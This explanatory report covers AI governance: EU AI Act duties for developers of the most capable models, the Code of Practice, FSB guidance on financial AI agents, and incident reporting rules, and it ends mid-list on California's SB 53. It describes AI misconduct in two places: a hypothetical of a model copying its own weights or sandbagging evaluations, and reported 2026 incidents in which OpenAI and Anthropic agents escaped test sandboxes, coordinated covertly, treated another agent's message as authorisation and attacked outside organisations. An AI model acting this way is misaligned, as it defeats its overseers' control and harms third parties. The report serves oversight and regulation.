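# Governance, risk management and systemic resilience requirements for generative AI and AI agents

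## What is being regulated, and by whom

Generative AI governance covers the laws, supervisory guidance and voluntary standards under which companies assess the risks of their AI systems, monitor how those systems behave, report failures and keep essential services running when a system breaks down. A generative AI model produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that plans and uses tools to take actions, such as sending a payment, with limited human involvement.

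Several kinds of authority write the rules. The European Union's AI Act covers the whole economy. The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems under the Act. Financial supervisors apply their own rules to the banks, insurers and brokers they license, whatever technology those firms use. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, publishes non-binding recommendations.

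### From the model to the customer

A bank might offer its customers an agent to manage their savings. A customer could give the agent the goal of keeping £2,000 in the current account and putting the rest wherever it earns the most interest without being tied up for more than three months. The agent would then check the balance every day, compare rates, open accounts and transfer money.

More than one company usually does the work behind that service. A model developer trained the model. A software firm turned it into a savings agent by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to the payment system and setting its limits. The bank offered the agent under its own name and licence, and the customer authorised it to move the money. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe much the same chain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, and add that several firms may work in the middle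 of it, in sequence or in parallel.

EU law uses "provider" for the company that builds a model or an AI system and "deployer" for the organisation that uses one. Reed and colleagues instead use "deployer" for the software firm between the model company and the bank. In this report, a developer is any company that builds a model or an AI system, so the model company and the software firm are both developers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or services, in this case the bank.

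One company can fill two of these roles. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large international bank whose own engineers built a fraud-detection agent. Most financial firms, however, depend on outside models. In the survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of firms ran internal workflows on such models, and 76% used models from OpenAI.

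Suppose the agent misreads a notice clause and puts £30,000 into an account that the customer cannot touch for a year. The model developer may have known that the model makes mistakes with long contracts, but not that anyone would use it to read savings terms. The bank knew what the agent was for, but perhaps nobody had told it about the weakness. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why such knowledge does not reach companies further down the supply chain: suppliers keep it confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when one company's technology is combined with another's. The FSB also warns that some suppliers may change a model after launch without adequate notice.

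Regulators, firms and AI vendors disagree about who should answer for the £30,000. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm. This was the regulators' most common answer, but only 18% of firms and 16% of AI vendors chose it. Firms and vendors more often preferred to decide case by case. The regulators' preference is practical because a bank can lose its licence and its customers know how to reach it. But a bank cannot fix a fault it cannot see, so Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible while extending duties to developers and integrators according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

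### When a system acts

A savings chatbot that recommends an account leaves the decision with the customer, who can refuse, though Reed and colleagues concede that in practice people may approve whatever a machine suggests. An agent with permission to transfer money removes that chance to refuse.

The customer has delegated more than the instruction suggests. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which passes to the agent. "Wherever it earns the most interest" permits many choices the customer never considered, such as a deposit with a foreign institution outside the national guarantee scheme.

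Access to tools determines how much damage a mistake can do. A chatbot that misreads a notice clause writes a wrong sentence, but an agent with payment credentials that makes the same mistake sends a wrong transfer. A malfunction or an attacker can also reach other systems through the agent's connections to databases, account systems and other agents. The damage can build up quickly, since an agent working overnight may complete thousands of transfers before anyone at the bank opens the log, and the bank may be unable to recall some of them.

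A failure rate that is tolerable in a single answer can become serious over a long task because, as the FSB notes, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Suppose that each step succeeds 999 times in 1,000 and that errors are independent. A task of 300 steps then finishes without any error with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one run in four contains a mistake. This figure is only an illustration, since real agents correct some of their own errors and real errors tend to cluster. The FSB also considers real-time human monitoring impractical as the use of agents grows, and suggests that some monitoring may need a second AI system.

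One response is to treat the agent like a member of staff, since a bank already answers for its employees. The FSB's June 2026 proposals invite firms to consider adapting their personnel controls to agents as "synthetic employees", according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Reed and colleagues think the comparison fails. An agent may confuse correlation with cause, or have a different tolerance for risk from the bank's, and the bank may find the difference hard to identify. If asked to explain its output, the agent will generate a plausible account that need not reflect how the model produced it. The comparison is more useful for permissions than for accountability. Banks already cap what a junior clerk may pay out alone, and they can cap an agent's payments in the same way.

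### Four duties in plain words

Almost every instrument in this field asks for some version of the same four things.

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, before launch and again whenever the system or its use changes. For the savings agent, the bank would ask what would happen if the agent misread a contract, a fraudster planted instructions on a web page it reads, or the model developer released a new version. One of the risks to assess is model risk, the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or used wrongly.

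Monitoring means checking the system's behaviour once it is in use. The bank might track how often customers reverse a transfer, or whether the agent has begun to favour one institution for no clear reason.

Human oversight means arrangements for people to approve, watch, correct or stop what the system does. It can be tight, as in the fraud-detection case the FSB describes, where the agent proposes new detection rules and the bank's analysts review and approve each one before it takes effect. That works when the analysts can keep up with the proposals. A savings agent with 100,000 customers would produce more decisions than any team could review, so the bank would more plausibly require approval only above a certain sum and keep a kill switch, a control that halts or restricts one firm's system.

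Operational resilience is the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption while essential services continue. It is separate from whether an AI agent behaves well. A savings agent that never makes a bad transfer still fails its customers if the developer's service goes down on the day rent is due and the bank has no other way to move their money back. If many banks rely on that developer, they share a concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

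Reed and colleagues examined UK rules on content platforms, data protection and financial services, as well as the EU AI Act, and found a similar routine in all four: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures, then correct them. They object to the first step, which assumes that a firm can foresee what its system might do. That assumption is weaker for an agent that can choose how to pursue its goal than for the software these regimes were written for.

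### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The phrase "systemic risk" has one meaning in the AI Act and another in finance, and the two have little in common beyond scale.

The AI Act defines systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole arising from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act identifies these models partly by whether the computation used to train them exceeds a threshold. The harm can spread through the many products built on one model. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk in this sense, whether or not banks use it.

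In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and damages the wider economy. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reported financial authorities' warnings about threats to financial stability, including stretched share valuations and cyber weaknesses. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), which prompted the article, warned of a possible disorderly correction in markets and of the risks from frontier AI. The FSB traces the danger from AI to four sources: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour among market participants, cyber attacks, and weak models, data and governance.

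The savings agent could pose a systemic risk in one sense but not the other. Suppose fifty banks offer similar agents, and after a bad news story all of them move customers' money out of the same mid-sized lender on the same morning. The lender could fail within hours, even though each agent followed its instructions and the underlying model may fall well short of the AI Act's most capable category. The term is also used loosely. The foreword to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report lists data privacy and model hallucinations (false but plausible outputs) as "systemic risks", which doesn't fit either definition well. The sections that follow use "systemic risk (AI Act sense)" for the first meaning and "financial stability risk" for the second.

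### What law, guidance and voluntary standards can compel

Binding law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Depending on the statute, the authority can demand documents, impose fines, order a company to change or withdraw a product or, in finance, revoke its licence. These duties apply only to those the law covers. A duty on banks, for example, does not apply to the company that trained the model they use unless a legislature has extended it to that company.

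Supervisory guidance explains how a supervisor expects firms to meet existing rules. Departing from it is not usually an offence in itself, but the supervisor may conclude that a bank that ignores it has broken the underlying rule, such as a duty to maintain adequate risk controls. The supervisor can then use its legal powers to demand a remedy. If guidance leaves out agents, the underlying rules still apply to the savings agent, but the bank has to work out what they require.

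Voluntary standards are not legally binding in themselves, but they can affect firms indirectly. The FSB's charter provides that its activities "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". The FSB published the final version of its practices for financial firms on 15 October 2026, and according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), these are also flexible and non-binding. Following them does not excuse a firm from local law. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), written as advice to clients, the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors do their work. A bank can also write a voluntary standard into its contract with a software supplier, which makes the standard enforceable in court.

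Regulators draw on all of these. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that the external frameworks regulators used most often were the EU AI Act (42%), financial guidance from standard-setting bodies (41%) and the voluntary AI standards of the international bodies ISO and IEC (27%).

### How many financial firms use agents

The broadest recent count comes from the same Cambridge survey, in which 52% of responding financial firms reported active adoption of agentic AI, defined as systems that pursue a goal through autonomous, multi-step sequences of actions. That total combines 29% that were running pilots with 23% that had gone further. The university's own announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "experimenting" with agents. Neither term fits the whole group, which ranges from firms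 where one team is testing one tool to firms already using agents at scale.

The sample was 628 organisations: 203 fintechs (technology-led financial firms), 149 traditional institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. The 52% figure is based on the first two groups, which total 352 firms, so the 23% represents about 80 firms worldwide. The organisations responded between October 2025 and January 2026, so the figures are almost a year old, and the field changes quickly.

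Participation was voluntary, and the firms assessed themselves. The Cambridge researchers acknowledge that firms already keen on AI were probably more likely to reply, which would raise the adoption figure. The large share of fintechs would also raise it, since 57% of them reported adoption against 45% of traditional institutions. Small firms may lower it, since more than a third of the sample had fewer than 50 employees, and 47% of these firms reported adoption against 57% of larger ones. Only 19 respondents had more than 50,000 employees, so the survey provides little evidence about the giant banks whose failure would do the most damage.

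A survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, cited by the Cambridge researchers, found that 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agents and 21% had put them into production. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting high adoption, but its production figure is close to Cambridge's 23%. Just over a fifth is therefore a safer estimate of serious use than a half.

Most of this use is more routine than the savings agent. Reuters lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, and in June 2026 the FSB saw little evidence that anyone was using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Better figures would have to come from supervisors, who can require firms to provide them. But in October 2025 the FSB found that many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the vulnerabilities AI creates, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption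 and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

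## EU duties on developers of the most capable models

Supervisors can question a bank about its agents, but most of those agents run on models trained by other companies. Articles 51 to 55 of the EU's AI Act place duties directly on those companies, with the heaviest on developers of the most capable models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

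### Which models the Act covers

Developers of all general-purpose AI models have some duties. As a working test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this test may still not count as general-purpose, and one that fails it may. Under Articles 53 and 54, the developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

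Developers must inform companies that build on their models. In the case of the savings agent, this duty could allow the software firm to learn that the model makes mistakes with long contracts. If the developer withholds that information, the firm can report a breach through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the criteria for classifying a model as posing systemic risk. The main criterion is "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as amended to 27 July 2026). A cluster of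 10,000 chips, each completing a quadrillion operations a second, would pass that threshold in under 12 days.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission lists test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. A fairly small model that powers many agents could therefore qualify.

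Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that its model will meet it. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so many will know before training ends. The developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

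The training compute threshold for the extra duties is becoming outdated. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice, the Commission's guide to complying with these rules, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face those duties. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but a year later it was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

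Companies that adapt someone else's model usually do not take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model legally becomes its developer only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. Writing standing instructions for a savings agent and connecting it to a payment system involves no training, so the duties stay with the company that trained the model.

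### Four duties and a voluntary code

*Article 55*, as reproduced on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists four further duties for developers of the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the AI Act defines them, from the model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware that holds it from attack. These duties also apply to developers that give their models away under open-source licences.

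Article 55 is short and contains no numbers. The Code of Practice supplies the detail, and its Safety and Security chapter covers these four duties. Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed as of May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means and, according to Christoph, can expect more requests for information. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to a statement of the Code's objectives on the Future of Life Institute's site.

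### One risk through every step: loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Suppose a developer is preparing a model that can carry out long office tasks unattended. Its engineers worry that the model might copy its weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) to an outside server where nobody could switch it off. The steps below come from the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but the test results and risk levels are invented.

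**Framework.** The developer starts with a framework, a standing document that describes how it manages such risks. The framework must define risk tiers and outline the protections each tier requires. It must also set points during development for quick tests and estimate when the developer's models will reach the next tier. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework at least once a year.

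**Risk identification.** The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks, for example to fundamental rights or public health. It then writes scenarios, such as one in which the model is helping the company's engineers with routine maintenance when it finds a password for the store of weights, rents a server and copies itself there before anyone reads the log.

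To analyse the risk, the developer gathers outside evidence such as research and past incidents, tests the model, works out how the model's behaviour could lead to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The developer continues monitoring after release. For this scenario, the engineers might test whether the model can get the weights out by instructing it to do so in a replica of the company's network. They would also give it ordinary maintenance work with the password in view, to see whether it tries without instructions.

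A model may perform below its ability in a test because the testers used poor prompts or because it detected the test and held back. The Code requires methods that reduce the chance of either. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. For most risks, the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time to design, run and analyse an evaluation.

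If the model fails in all 100 attempts to remove the weights, its true success rate could still be 3%. A model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row in about one series out of twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company that runs thousands of sessions a day could not treat 3% as zero.

The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with its tiers. At tier 1, the model cannot remove the weights even from a badly defended network. At tier 2, it can remove them from a badly defended network but not from one protected like the developer's own. At tier 3, it can defeat the developer's own defences. The Code requires tiers to be measurable, to refer to capabilities and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and protections that fail.

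If the model is at tier 2, the developer must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add protections and repeat the assessment before going further. Where necessary, the developer must also hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. These duties apply to further development and internal use as well as to sale, which matters because the scenario takes place inside the company.

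**Mitigations.** Safety measures change or limit what the model does. The developer could train it to refuse attempts to copy weights, monitor its outputs, or give vetted customers access first. The developer must then test whether these measures hold up under attack. Security measures protect the weights through encryption, a register of every copy, and strict limits on which people and software can access them. The Code lists AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees. Its defences against a model that tries to remove its own weights include sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

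**Model report.** By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office access to a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. In this example, one condition might be engineers giving the model permission to change network settings. The report includes the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months, and sooner if new tools, new uses or an incident undermine the original reasoning.

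### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns the people who carry out these steps. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which appeared in October, concentrates on how companies should divide the work, because it finds the need for clarification greatest there. It combines a legal reading of the commitment with practice from other safety-critical industries, and ends in a checklist for developers. The commitment divides the work into four responsibilities:

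- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or head of product. They manage the risk and the response to incidents. In the example, the head of research would have to put the sandbox in place.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. This person would point out that 100 failed attempts do not prove the model safe.
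- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another independent body. Its members would ask why the company wants to release a tier 2 model and whether the safety margin is wide enough.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate. The auditor would check that the engineers ran the tests as the framework describes and report the answer to the board.

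Large companies that adopt this division, as appropriate to their risks, are presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simpler version. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions.

Banks have long separated business, risk control and audit in much the same way. The separation guards against a head of product approving their own work. It offers less protection when the whole leadership wants to release a model before a competitor does, because the board appoints the executives and the company pays the auditors.

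### Where the Code addresses agents

The Safety and Security chapter applies to models, not to the agents and other systems that companies build with them. It affects agents indirectly, through what developers must consider when they assess a model.

The Code's appendix lists potential sources of risk, including a model's capacity to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools and evade human oversight. It also covers circumstances such as the model's access to tools and other AI systems, and the amount of human oversight. Two of the listed tendencies, collusion with other AI systems and conflict or poor coordination with them, arise only when systems interact. The possible mitigations mentioned in the Code include identifiers for agents, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

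The Code requires developers to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, with equivalent tools and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model plan and act. Expected use includes any integration that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes the ways companies already use similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out the same use for its own. Testing a model only as a chatbot would therefore breach the Code if the developer expected customers to give the model payment credentials. The developer must also update its report if the model gains significant new tools or uses after release.

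These provisions would still do little for the customer whose £30,000 the savings agent locked away, because one misread notice clause is not large-scale harm. If fifty banks' agents emptied the same lender, that would come closer to being covered, because the Code lists economic security among the subjects a developer should consider. But the Code counts only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and agents could cause such a run without them. The developer would also struggle to test for this risk, because it depends on how many banks use similar agents and what limits each bank has set.

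### What the AI Office can do

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The 2026 amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not change these dates.

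Christoph describes three powers that the office can use in sequence. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert, it can use Article 92 to evaluate the model, appoint outside experts and request access, including to source code. Under Article 93, it can require compliance or mitigation and, in the most serious cases, make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

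The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. WSGR warns that refusing a request for information or access can itself lead to a fine.

The office prefers to start by discussing with a developer how it assesses and reduces risk, and can use formal powers if that fails. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them. Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's commitments legally binding. The developer in the example might offer to keep its tier 2 model in a sandbox during internal work, and the Commission could accept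 that and close the matter. Dialogue makes sense while the developer knows far more about the model than the regulator does, but outsiders may never learn what the office asked for or what the developer changed.

Staffing limits all of this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July 2026. A year earlier, the Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. They also urged the Commission to pay more and hire faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done. The office can draw on the 60-member Scientific Panel and on its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose appointment the European Commission reported in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*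 (2026). Advisers can improve an evaluation, but the office still needs staff to read every model report and follow up on the answers.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55.

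Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she did not name them. The office asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, which probably explains why Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of recipients in the dozens.

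On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that summer in which their models gained access to outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the Euronews report, which also said the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also named both companies. Virkkunen named neither in her quoted remarks in October, but she mentioned the same subjects as the August requests, so the requests Euronews reported may be the August ones. The date and subjects of the first requests are well established, but the recipients are known only from press reports.

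Bot Mutiny also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 55 supports the view that it does, because it requires developers to address risks from a model's development. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A developer could therefore argue that a model still in testing falls outside the Act, even if it has already broken into someone else's computers.

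### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The main objection to the Code is that developers set their own acceptance criteria. Two developers with identical models might define their risk tiers differently, so that one refuses to release a model the other considers safe, and both could claim to follow the Code. Each has a commercial reason to set the unacceptable tier just above the risk level of its next product. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the final version has less detail on risk frameworks than earlier drafts and relies more on general principles. The AI Office therefore has fewer specific requirements to enforce.

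Defenders of the system can reply that the office can still challenge the criteria a developer chooses. The office receives both developers' frameworks and reports, so it can see that one developer is more lenient and ask why. Because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods of estimating risk, the office can use the stricter developer's methods as evidence against the other. It can then run its own tests and demand stronger protections. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

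The reply is legally correct but weaker in practice. A developer can release a model without the office's approval, and the full model report may arrive three weeks later. By then thousands of companies may have built products on the model, so a recall would hurt people who did nothing wrong. The developer also designed most of the tests, and repeating them would take much of a small unit's time.

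Hiring more staff would do less to fix the lack of an agreed limit. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how likely a loss of control may be before a developer must stop. If the office thought a possible 3% success rate was too high, it would have to rely on the general duty to mitigate risk, and the developer could challenge that judgement in court. With a published limit for even one of the four named risks, the office would have something firmer to enforce, and developers would know before release where it is likely to object.

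## Reporting serious incidents, and the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents had its first major test in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The duty already applied, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. California's own reporting law was in force, and New York had passed one that had not yet taken effect.

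### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had left out some of the safeguards that its public products have, to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on a research model the company calls Internal Model 1 did most of the damage, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part.

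OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access. The agents found weaknesses in a shared internal service, used it as a message board and reached the internet through it. Agents stuck on a task then searched outside services for answers. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, and over that weekend they spread through several of its internal server clusters.

The attack did not help the agents cheat. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 198 (93%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

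The message board also weakened the agents' restraint. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing agents one at a time would not have shown how easily an agent could accept another agent's message in place of human permission.

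### Harm and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data. It had reported the attack to the police. It knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was.

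OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed that its models were responsible. In an update a week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. In its full report in August, it said that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

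Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Other AI executives wanted more information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the investigation was under way. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, then published it on 26 August.

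In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the message board and other cases of forbidden internet access. The agents' activity caused an outage of the shared service on 4 July, and the security team rebuilt the service. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so OpenAI resumed the evaluations. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

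OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also locked away Internal Model 1 and postponed its largest planned training run.

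Public knowledge of the incident now depends less on OpenAI, the company responsible. Before the August report, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that almost everything known about the incident came from OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. The account of what happened inside OpenAI between May and July still relies mainly on the company's own statements.

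### Other incidents at AI developers

Anthropic disclosed a similar failure the same summer. One of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also names Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents.

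Two more OpenAI cases, both from May, became public in September. In one, thousands of its agents took over a German wiki. The agents were allowed to read the site but not post on it. They got round the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to exchange tips on their tasks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

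The other case concerned RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent security researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted it and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported both accounts on 18 September. That week OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

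### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The definition also refers to an "AI system", although Article 55 applies to developers of models.

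Article 55 requires the developer to report relevant information about a serious incident, including possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadline at two to 15 days, depending on the harm. This period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

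The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not list separately. A break-in that caused no lasting damage could therefore be reportable under the Code even if it is debatable whether the Act covers it. Companies might hesitate to report such a case for fear of conceding fault, but the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

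Near misses fall below the reporting threshold, but the Code still requires developers to consider them when identifying risks (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A near miss can also oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

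A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It must follow the framework and review it every year. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

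SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the conduct that counts, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user.

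Frontier developers must report four types of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
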